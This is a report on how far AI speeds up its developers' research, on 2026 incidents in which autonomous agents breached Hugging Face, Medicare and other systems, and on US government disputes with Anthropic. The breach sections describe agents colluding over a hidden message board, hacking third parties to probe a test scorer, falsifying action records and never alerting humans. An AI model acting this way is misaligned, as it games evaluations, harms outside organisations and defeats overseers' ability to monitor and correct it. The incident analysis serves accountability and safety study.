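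## How much AI speeds up its own developers

A developer can use its current model to build a better one sooner. If the better model speeds up research even more, a lead of a few months could grow into the outsized power that Cotra fears. But rivals that gain as much from their own models would keep up, and several companies would share the power, as Christiano's view implies.

### The feedback loop

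Researchers use a model to write code and test ideas, so they find improvements faster. Those improvements go into the next model, which can do more of the work on the one after that. Revenue also strengthens this loop because it pays for more chips, as in Davidson's model. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that frontier companies' revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an eightfold annual rate in early 2026.

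Using AI to build AI keeps accelerating progress only if each new model speeds up research more than the last, and by enough to make up for the growing difficulty of finding improvements. If one tool doubles the pace of research and later tools add nothing, progress settles at twice its old speed.

Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, by an OpenAI employee writing in a personal capacity, defines "weak recursion" as a technology being an important input to making more of itself, as when Iron Age smiths used iron to make more iron. In "strong recursion", a technology would plan and carry out the development of its successor on its own. The author sees ample evidence of weak recursion at Anthropic and OpenAI but almost none of strong recursion.

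### Code, experiments and research directions

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* separates research from engineering, which includes writing code and setting up infrastructure. OpenAI divides the work into six phases: choosing research directions, designing approaches, building code and datasets, running experiments, analysing results and communicating findings. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's researchers increased their use of agents across these phases between January and August, but rarely used them for high-level planning.

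AI can write code quickly because running the code soon reveals many of its mistakes. Experiments also need chips, and a training run may take weeks no matter how fast the AI that launched it works. Choosing a research direction is even harder to hand over to AI, because nobody knows whether the choice was good until the experiments are finished, and a bad choice wastes the computing power they used.

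AI can therefore do most of one kind of work and still speed up the whole only a little. Suppose that out of every 100 hours, researchers spend 40 on coding, 30 on experiments and 30 on deciding what to try:

| What AI takes over | Human hours left | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 80% of coding, but people spend 10 hours reviewing it | 78 | 1.3 times |
| 80% of coding | 68 | 1.5 times |
| All coding | 60 | 1.7 times |
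| 80% of coding and of experimental work | 44 | 2.3 times |
| 80% of everything | 20 | 5 times |

Programmers call this limit Amdahl's law. Anthropic has run into it. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Claude produces so much code that human review has become the bottleneck. The lower rows of the table show why the speed-up could still grow quickly once AI takes on more kinds of work. But these rows include only human time, so a team that also has to wait for chips would gain less.

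### What Anthropic and OpenAI report

Anthropic says that Claude wrote over 80 per cent of the code the company merged into its shared codebase in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. The figure doesn't measure how useful the code was.

In *Because 8 ≈ e², Anthropic's researcher uplift is plausibly >2x*, Thomas Kwa of METR uses another of Anthropic's figures, an eightfold rise in code output, to argue that the company's researchers may get more than twice as much done. Suppose that coding used to take half their time. If every result needed code and other work in fixed proportions, even instant coding could only double the number of results, and researchers would have no use for more than twice as much code. They produced eight times as much, so the extra code was presumably worth something to them. In the version that METR published in July, Kwa adds that if code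 is a poor substitute for other work, coding must have become at least 23 times as fast.

The argument fails if much of the extra code has little value. Demirer and colleagues estimated an elasticity of 0.25 for software production. With that elasticity, Kwa's kind of model would require coding to be about 270 times as fast, which is hard to believe. Kwa says that others at METR disagree with him, and that Claude checked the mathematics but no second person did.

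In September 2026, Anthropic published a broader measure, estimating that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Claude does this work under human supervision, and Anthropic used its own models to rate it. In Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Benjamin Todd extrapolates from Anthropic's data that Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027, but six months of growth from almost nothing is a weak basis for that forecast.

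An outside test from July 2026 was less favourable to AI's research ability. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.8 agents the questions behind two unpublished research papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did no better on one of the papers. Two cases are too few to establish a success rate, and newer models may do better, but the results fit the view that AI is better at engineering than at research judgement.

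OpenAI announced in September that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". OpenAI uses the term for a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. But Help Net Security reports that agents needed human intervention on more than half of the four- to eight-hour tasks they completed successfully.

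That month, Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, read OpenAI's chart of results on real research tasks as flat. But OpenAI has since published an estimate that agents' unaided success rate on tasks of four to eight hours rose from 13 per cent in March to 35 per cent in October. The rate varied with the work, from 79 per cent for monitoring training runs to 35 per cent for launching them and 25 per cent for writing the code that serves models to users.

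OpenAI also asked its researchers what they would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40 per cent of their team's staff or, in a separate question, 30 per cent of its computing power. If a team's output is proportional to its staff, researchers who would give up 40 per cent must think agents make the remaining staff at least 1/0.6, or about 1.7, times as productive. The same calculation for computing power gives at least 1.4. These figures are based on opinions, but are far lower than the gains Anthropic's staff report.

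### Staff estimates and controlled trials

The Indian Express reports that in informal polls at Anthropic, users of its most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. This was double what staff had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR considered the polls very weak evidence because staff put little effort into their answers and one person's gain doesn't carry over to the whole company. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* criticized an earlier claim of a fourfold gain because Anthropic had published almost nothing about how it ran the survey.

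People can also be wrong about whether AI helps them at all. Second Thoughts' *Not So Fast* describes a randomised trial that METR ran in spring 2025 with 16 experienced open-source developers and 246 of their own tasks. The developers took 19 per cent longer when they could use AI, but believed it had made them 20 per cent faster.

That trial used much older tools, and METR has had trouble repeating it. In February 2026, METR reported that some developers no longer wanted to work without AI, and that others withheld the tasks they expected AI to help with most. METR had also cut pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have put people off. The new trial therefore missed some of the heaviest users and probably understated AI's benefit.

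### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's November assessment relies less on opinion because it mainly measures how fast the models themselves improve. METR staff studied benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and AI use at Anthropic, and held about 15 interviews. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but they would not have been surprised if the figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

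The index behind this conclusion gives 1.9, but the result depends on the method. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports a range of 1.1 to 2.9 across different analyses of the benchmarks, and 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) gives METR's two possible explanations for the 1.4 figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

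Estimates of the acceleration also depend heavily on whether they include unreleased models. In September, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 put the acceleration at 1.5 or more but found no sustained doubling of the pace attributable to AI. The card for Haiku 5.5 gave 1.7. METR's estimate of 1.9 is higher because it included newer internal models, the latest of which finished training in September or October. Mowshowitz concedes that someone who looked only at public models could still argue that Anthropic made one jump with Mythos and otherwise kept to its old pace.

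METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of it. If the pace has doubled, it would then have risen by about 20 per cent without AI's help, which means AI has multiplied it by about 1.7. Even METR's central estimate is therefore compatible with the Opus 5.5 card's finding that AI had not yet doubled the pace.

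The 80 per cent figure is the least certain part of the assessment. METR thinks other causes probably played a large role in late 2025. Epoch AI's earlier study, *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures but linked it to reasoning models. A better training method can speed up progress even if people invented it without AI's help. METR also warns that Anthropic's progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow.

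Hyperdimensional adds that METR ruled out only training compute. AI agents also need computing power to write code, design experiments and analyse results, and developers have enormously increased their use of it for this work since METR's baseline period. On this reading, Anthropic's researchers are faster partly because the company buys them far more AI labour. AI would still be speeding up research, but the gain would depend on how much the company could keep spending.

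The result surprised many specialists. Mowshowitz writes that METR's own team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. In METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), experts put the chance of a threefold acceleration by 2029 at 20 per cent, and experienced forecasters put it at 8 per cent. They were forecasting growth in effective compute rather than benchmark scores, so METR's finding doesn't directly test their predictions.

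### Whether the loop can sustain itself

METR saw no evidence that limits on algorithms, computing power or data would stop progress over the next 12 months. It has little confidence in this, because its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment. Anthropic told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people, though fully autonomous contributions may soon matter more. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying METR had concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

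The chain-reaction formula from Yudkowsky's argument, 1/(1 − k), gives a rough idea of how far a speed-up of 1.7 is from runaway improvement, which begins at k = 1. That speed-up corresponds to a k of about 0.4, but the true value is probably lower because k counts only improvements that AI finds without human help.

Naam estimated in September, before METR's report, that the loop would have to be about 5 to 10 times as strong as it was to sustain itself. If his measure of strength works like k, then k was between 0.1 and 0.2, and the speed-up was only 1.1 to 1.25 times. METR's evidence suggests that the loop is stronger than that but still far too weak to sustain itself.

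Anthropic expects the loop to strengthen. It told investors in its amended prospectus, quoted by Hyperdimensional, that it "may imminently meet" its safety policy's definition of dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI. It also warned that its models may advance "more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" matching safety measures, according to *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test*. A prospectus has to disclose serious risks, so these warnings don't show that Anthropic considers either event certain. But its business plan depends on such a loop, and in November Amodei called for legal speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement.

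### Whether the leader pulls away

If Anthropic had started level with its rivals and it alone had doubled its pace for a year, it would have made two years' progress while they made one. With capability doubling every four months at the old pace, that one-year lead would make its models about eight times as capable as theirs.

The public models of the leading American companies show no such gap and remain only a few months apart. Anthropic may have started behind, as Naam suggests, or its benchmark scores may exaggerate its progress. Its rivals have probably sped up too. The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day in October at list prices, up from just over $600 in mid-August. The gap between unreleased models could be wider, but Anthropic and OpenAI have both published major mathematical results from theirs.

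So far, the evidence suggests that the leading companies are keeping pace with one another more than that one is pulling away. Using AI to speed up AI development may still widen the gap between these companies and everyone else. At $2,400 a day, one researcher's AI use comes to $600,000 over a year of 250 working days, and the heaviest-using tenth of OpenAI's researchers each use at least $23,000 a day. Developers pay less than list price to run their own models, but a university or a small open-weight developer could not afford AI labour on this scale. Chinese developers have far less computing power than American ones, so they too would gain less from a model of the same quality.

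### What independent measurement would require

Models clearly save their developers' researchers a great deal of work. It is much less certain how much sooner the next models arrive as a result, because the best estimate comes from a single, heavily redacted assessment by METR. METR took no payment from Anthropic, but it had to accept the company's redactions. McCandlish defended the redactions, saying they protect commercial secrets and avoid giving other developers "a roadmap" for going faster. Both reasons are plausible, but the redactions mean outsiders have to take METR's judgement on trust.

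A developer's own public statements are weak evidence of how much AI speeds up its research. In May, METR judged that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a small and loosely worded staff survey. In its August report, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version was less certain. There, Anthropic thought it plausible that the overall factor exceeded 2, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

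In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a measure that all developers could publish. A language model gives a probability to every possible next token in a text, and perplexity summarises how well it predicts them:

perplexity = exp(−average of ln p)

where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that always gives the right token a one-in-eight chance has a perplexity of 8, and a better model scores lower. OpenAI published its own values, including one for an unreleased model.

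The measure covers only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* notes that OpenAI's perplexity scores changed little in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, while other kinds of training made its models far more useful. Perplexity has improved sharply since GPT-5.3. Developers also split text into tokens differently, so their scores are hard to compare, and the researcher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of OpenAI's graph is partly an artefact. Even a perfect version would measure only how fast models improve, not how much of the improvement comes from AI.

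To isolate AI's contribution, evaluators would have to compare similar research done with different amounts of AI help. Few researchers would now agree to work without AI, but a developer could give each new model to randomly chosen teams a month before other teams. Evaluators could then compare how much teams with and without early access improved a model on agreed tests, using the same computing power. They would need to repeat this at several developers, because METR's assessment covers only Anthropic, and whether a lead grows depends on how much more AI speeds up one developer than another.

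## Actions by AI agents that their developers did not order

Faster research gives a developer more capable models, but these add to its power only if it can direct them. In 2026, AI agents broke into the systems of several companies and a government, although nobody had told them to.

### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. In the test, ExploitGym, an agent receives a program with a known flaw and must use that flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag. OpenAI ran the test in an environment it had meant to isolate from the internet. To measure the models' full abilities, it also switched off the safeguards that normally block hacking.

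Between 11 and 13 July, the agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI reports that they ran their own code on 41 of the company's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. In under 13 hours, they went from running code on one server to having administrator access across several groups of machines.

Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research then spent six days at OpenAI studying about 1,300 records of the agents' actions and written reasoning. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, each of which was supposed to work alone. About 1,200 of them found a way to leave one another messages. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. About 95 per cent of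 the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work in teams. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

The agents were trying to pass tasks that may have had no solution. Of OpenAI's 898 ExploitGym tasks, 198 have never been solved by any model, and 93 per cent of the tasks that came up on the message board were among those 198. OpenAI describes the agents as looking for answers online, but Wijk and colleagues found that most mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 expressed interest in the scorer, and it was the main motive for about 60. About 30 mainly wanted solutions or the records of earlier attempts. These counts are rough because the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol classify the records and could not rule out that it had misled them.

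The attack was also unnecessary. The agents had already worked out how to produce the correct flags, but they expected the scorer to reject any flag not obtained through the intended flaw. OpenAI's scorer did not check for this, so they could have submitted the flags and passed.

Nobody at OpenAI ordered the attack, but the agents gave orders to one another. While one agent was active, it sent about a tenth of all assignments on the message board, and others could put a plan on hold or veto it. Many noted in their reasoning that the attack went beyond their task. One wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another refused to take part, and a third vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset. Wijk and colleagues found three to six agents that considered alerting a human, but found none that did so.

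### Who noticed, and when

OpenAI had several warnings. In May, one of its teams saw an agent using an earlier message board and found cases of agents reaching the internet without permission. After a security alert on 27 June, staff found agents moving through the internal network and decided the test could continue. A week later, the agents overloaded a shared service, and OpenAI discovered they had gained administrator control of it. The company rebuilt the service and restarted its hacking tests on 7 July, the day before agents reached the internet again.

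Hugging Face detected the breach first, with the help of AI that sorts security alerts. Its *Security incident disclosure*, published on 16 July 2026, said that an autonomous AI system had attacked the company, but that the company did not know whose system it was. Hugging Face had tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because the records contained real attack code. It used the open-weight model GLM-5.2 instead, which helped it do in hours what would usually have taken days.

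On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. It began to discover its part in the attack only after an alert on 19 July about a separate intrusion by its agents into OpenAI's own systems. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that these agents could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials from OpenAI's security monitoring tool. Investigators connected the two cases on 20 July. OpenAI told Hugging Face that day and the public the day after.

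By then the attack on Hugging Face had been over for a week. Many of the agents, including all the main coordinators, had stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, and Wijk and colleagues could not establish why. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July. OpenAI did not yet know about the attack, so it cannot have ended it on purpose.

### The Medicare portal and other incidents

According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, another OpenAI agent had already broken into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme, on 19 June and retrieved both public and non-public data. The agent was researching medical spending and had earlier failed to get non-public data from one Australian agency.

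The government did not notice the breach. OpenAI had recorded it internally by 12 August, after a review of billions of agent runs, and on 10 September it emailed an address that takes security tips from the public. The prime minister's office learned of it nine days later. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed the breach might have gone undiscovered without that email.

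The harm seems to have been small. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records, and Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* describes the portal as an old system that researchers use for aggregate statistics. Australia's deputy prime minister called the impact "relatively minor".

Other developers have had similar incidents. Anadolu Agency reported that Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April. Axios reported that Meta's models also hacked real systems during testing. AISI recorded 19 unsanctioned actions in 122 runs of its own. OpenAI has now told more than 100 organisations about security incidents in which its agents did things nobody intended.

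### A capability that somebody could use on purpose

These incidents can be taken as proof that developers already hold a powerful weapon. Unlike AISI's simulated networks, Hugging Face had automated detection and security staff, and the agents still gained wide access before anyone shut them out. OpenAI expects attackers to build and deliberately use similar groups of agents. Kwon told the Australian inquiry that others could intentionally repeat what his company's agents had done by accident.

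The missing safeguards do little to weaken this argument, because a developer that wanted to attack someone could switch off its own safeguards, as OpenAI did for the test. A thief with a copy of the weights could try to do the same. The missing safeguards would matter if the question were what an ordinary customer could do with ChatGPT.

It is less clear that anyone could direct such a group of agents well. People can direct agents to some extent, since the hackers who used Claude in 2025 chose about 30 targets for it. The agents in July also worked hard for the score OpenAI had asked them to achieve, so they might have worked just as hard to break into a company OpenAI named. But they also attacked OpenAI and other third parties, and they developed ways to falsify the record of their actions. Wijk and colleagues found falsified entries in about 7 per cent of the records, though all the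 ones they found were small tests.

An attacker who only wants to cause damage can accept agents that hit extra targets and exaggerate their success, but a company that wanted to steal one file from a rival unnoticed would be taking a great risk by using them. The agents were also trying to find a general way to fool the scorer, and despite their access, they had not found one by 13 July.

### A hazard that nobody commands

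The same facts can support the opposite conclusion, that AI agents are more a hazard for which developers are responsible than a weapon they can use. OpenAI did not choose Hugging Face as a target, did not know about the attack while it was happening and gained nothing from it. Afterwards it paused some of its work on new models. It also has to answer for actions it did not order. Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed it, and Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (2026) reports that Australia's government is seeking advice on whether the Medicare breach involved any offences.

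But OpenAI's lack of control was partly its own choice. It ran a very persistent model without the usual safeguards, gave some agents enough budget to work for days, and included tasks that may be unsolvable. In later experiments, OpenAI found that the instructions and software it uses in its products could make agents over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during the same test. A second model that reviews risky actions would have flagged most of the dangerous ones in each run that OpenAI checked. The company also says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach.

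If these results hold up, developers could command their agents much better simply by taking more care. However, OpenAI calls the experiments preliminary, and it designed them after it knew what to look for. Even a hundredfold reduction may be too little for a company that runs agents in such numbers. Suppose that 700 of 20,000 agents join an attack, or 3.5 per cent. A hundredfold reduction brings this down to 0.035 per cent, or about seven agents. If each agent acts independently, the chance that at least one of them attacks is

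1 − (1 − 0.00035)^20,000 ≈ 99.9%

Seven agents could do far less than 700, especially since the agents in July relied on one another's discoveries. But a single agent was enough to break into the Medicare portal.

The agent in the Medicare breach was working on an ordinary research question, so this behavior is not limited to hacking tests with impossible tasks. But like the agents in July, it was an internal agent without the safeguards of OpenAI's public models, and we can't tell from either breach how often a customer's agent would do the same.

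OpenAI therefore had only weak control over its agents in July. It could start them, and it could stop them once it understood what had happened, but it could not keep them to their task or see in time that they had left it. It ended the tests on 20 July and by 23 July had shut down the whole family of research models except one version, which it found and stopped six days later. The breach fails the fourth test of power because OpenAI did not direct it. The models' hacking ability could still give power to an owner who had better controls or did not care what they damaged.

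### What outsiders could not know in time

Outsiders can judge a developer's power only from what they know so far, and they learned the main facts late in both of OpenAI's cases.

| | Hugging Face | Medicare |
|---|---|---|
| The breach began | 11 July | 19 June |
| OpenAI connected its agents to it | 20 July (9 days later) | By 12 August (up to 54 days) |
| OpenAI told the victim | 20 July (9 days) | 10 September (83 days) |
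| The public learned of OpenAI's role | 21 July (10 days) | 24 September (97 days) |

The first case came out much sooner, largely because Hugging Face noticed the attack and published its own account. If a victim notices nothing, the public depends on the developer to find the incident and report it, so the number of known incidents is a minimum. OpenAI is still searching about 50 petabytes of data for others, at a cost of more than $500,000 a day. The size of that search helps explain why OpenAI took until August to find the Medicare breach, but not why it waited another four weeks to send the email. Kwon said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first, and should have told those affected much sooner.

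A 97-day delay is long given the speed of AI progress. If capability doubles every four months, a developer's best models become about 1.7 times as capable during the delay. When people learn what an agent did, they may be judging a system that its developer has already surpassed.

Early accounts can also mislead readers about who controls a capability. On 16 July, Hugging Face knew only that a large group of AI agents had attacked it, so an outsider could reasonably have concluded that a criminal group or a state had directed them. Five days later, the attack turned out to be an accident at OpenAI. On 29 July, Fortune (2026) wrote that the models might not have regarded their actions as cheating. Four weeks after that, Wijk and colleagues published reasoning in which agents acknowledged that the attack was out of bounds. The apparent culprit and motive changed over those weeks, although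 the known damage to Hugging Face changed little.

A developer that had ordered an attack could one day use the same uncertainty to call it an accident. Outsiders would need the agents' instructions and reasoning to check that claim. In this case the records support OpenAI's account, and The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* quotes Hugging Face's chief executive, who strongly believes there was "no malicious intent". The Decoder reports that METR thinks a full investigation of such an incident could take weeks or months, but Wijk and colleagues had six days on site. OpenAI chose which dates they could examine and could redact anything that was not public. Their agreement did not cover whether the attack was part of a wider pattern or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

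## Whether governments can overrule the developers

A firm whose AI decides which ports prosper has little power if its government can order it to serve every port on equal terms. In 2026 the US government tried twice to overrule Anthropic. Anthropic refused a demand in February to drop its limits on how the military could use Claude, but in June it obeyed within hours when the government ordered it to cut foreigners off from its newest models.

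The two cases tested different powers. A government can stop a model by giving its developer an order that the developer is afraid to disobey. It can direct what the model does only if the developer cooperates or the government has its own copy of the weights. It can replace the developer only if another company has a model of similar quality.

### The Pentagon's demand for "any lawful use"

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, and have had their own version, Claude Gov, since March 2025. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the government's dealings with Anthropic in detail. Anthropic's terms always ruled out two military uses: mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons select and attack targets without human involvement. At first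 the Pentagon did not treat these limits as a security risk. It granted Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of checks, and in July 2025 it signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

That autumn, the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept these two. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to include an "any lawful use" clause in every Pentagon contract for AI services. On 24 February he told Amodei that Claude had "exquisite capabilities", but that other suppliers had never raised such concerns and would never hold a veto over the Pentagon.

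Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 pm on 27 February. If it still refused to lift the restrictions on Claude, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, which lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without them.

In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) replied that the threats contradicted each other, because one treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other treated Claude as essential to it. He defended the limit on fully autonomous weapons by arguing that today's models are too unreliable to run them, though he wrote that such weapons might one day be vital. He objected to surveillance because the law had fallen behind. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine them into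 a detailed picture of anyone's life.

Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. If both sides meant what they said, they disagreed more about who would decide how the military used Claude than about the uses themselves.

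Thayer (2026) defends the Pentagon's position on behalf of the America First Policy Institute in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, arguing that armed forces that rely on a supplier for critical missions face uncertainty if the supplier keeps control over lawful uses of its product. Anthropic maintained that no private company should take part in operational decisions, and that its two exceptions concerned broad areas of use rather than particular missions.

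At 3:47 pm on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave them six months to phase it out. Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to the military. The war with Iran began the next day, and the military reportedly used Claude in it.

The Pentagon also kept negotiating with Anthropic. Right after the ban, it told the company "we are very close here", and in August the government was still discussing how to use Anthropic's newer model, Mythos, in sensitive work. The government could ban Anthropic, but it had not obtained Claude on its own terms.

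### The court rulings

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains why the courts could disagree.

| | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington (D.C. Circuit) |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, a defence procurement law | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
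| Who can pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Decision | For Anthropic on almost all claims, 27 August | For the Pentagon by two votes to one, 25 September |
| Main reason | The government was punishing Anthropic for its criticism | Anthropic trains Claude to refuse some tasks, and its motive does not matter |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that Anthropic has no access to Claude once it is running in a national security system. Anthropic cannot see directly how the Pentagon uses the model and has no technical means of enforcing its two limits, which exist only in a contract. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody fully understands. Lin concluded that officials wanted to make an example of Anthropic for its "arrogance", though she accepted that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

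These findings suggest that a developer gives up much of its control when it lets a government run a model on a closed network. If the Pentagon had quietly broken its promise, Anthropic might never have found out. Anthropic's remaining influence came from its ability to train the model and supply new versions.

The federal appeals court in Washington treated that influence as the risk. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it doing authorised work, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He did not doubt the company's good intentions. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon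 designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

The majority's reasoning could apply to other developers, because they also train their models to refuse some requests. In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). On 18 November, the government urged the court to refuse (Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026)). Morse thinks a rehearing is likely, because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026)). The case was still open in late November.

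Both rulings stand for now because they concern different laws. The Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' Pentagon work, but the D.C. Circuit's ruling does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the government. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer observes in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that the government "only had to win once" to create risks for contractors that rely on Claude.

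Losing the Pentagon as a customer cost Anthropic little. The agreement was worth at most $100 million a year, about 0.3 per cent of the company's revenue over the year to September, and that revenue kept growing quickly after the ban. Hegseth's order that contractors stop all business with Anthropic was much more dangerous. Amazon and Google supply Anthropic with computing power and also sell cloud services to the Pentagon. If the order had forced them to choose, Anthropic could have lost the data centres it runs on. A court protected Anthropic from this wider ban, the only measure in the dispute that might have destroyed the company. Lin ruled that Hegseth had no authority to impose it.

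Anthropic got less help in Washington, where the appeals court refused in April to suspend the designation while it considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with military supplies in wartime. Developers can challenge the government in court, but during a war the judges may let it act before they decide the case.

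### The order of 12 June

Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 to the public only days before the government stopped it. Fable 5 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards that Anthropic offered only to selected users. Mint's *Anthropic ‘abruptly’ disables Fable 5, Mythos 5* reports that the government's order arrived at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June. It required Anthropic to block access to both models for all foreign nationals inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees.

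Techzine's *EU investigates control directive of Anthropic AI models* reports that Anthropic turned off both models for all customers worldwide because it could not reliably separate its users by nationality. Older models such as Claude Opus 4.8 remained available.

Officials worried that a jailbreak, a way around Fable 5's safeguards, might let people use the model to find software flaws. Anthropic called the problem narrow and said it had not received detailed written evidence. The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the order as the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model. Under these controls, giving a foreigner access to a technology can count as an export even if that person is in California.

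The legal basis was disputed. The Economist, in an article in The Straits Times, called it unclear and suspected that the administration had wanted a worldwide shutdown all along and had used the rule about foreigners to pursue it. The Commerce Department still had not explained the controls when it lifted them, according to Zafar (2026), in *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access*.

The government restored access in stages. By 27 June, it had cleared Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to trusted cyber defenders, but it kept Fable 5 blocked (Constantin, *US clears Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 access for trusted cyber defenders*, 2026). Mythos 5 was the version with fewer safeguards, so its earlier return suggests that officials cared more about who was using the model than about how dangerous it was. Fable 5 came back on 1 July, 19 days after the order (The News International, *Fable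 5 returns*, 2026).

IO+'s *US lifts ban on Anthropic AI models in Europe* (2026) reports that Anthropic accepted three conditions: looking for and dealing with security risks in its models, immediately reporting malicious activity to federal officials, and coordinating with the government on safety standards and release procedures for all current and future models. If this second-hand account is right, the conditions matter more than the 19 days because they give the government a lasting role in later releases.

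The June order is the clearest evidence that the state can overrule a developer. In one evening, officials took Anthropic's most capable models off the market without having to prove their case first. But the order had serious drawbacks. American customers lost the models too, and 80 per cent of consumer use of Anthropic's products is overseas. Many of the company's staff are not American, so a long ban would have slowed research at one of the country's best laboratories.

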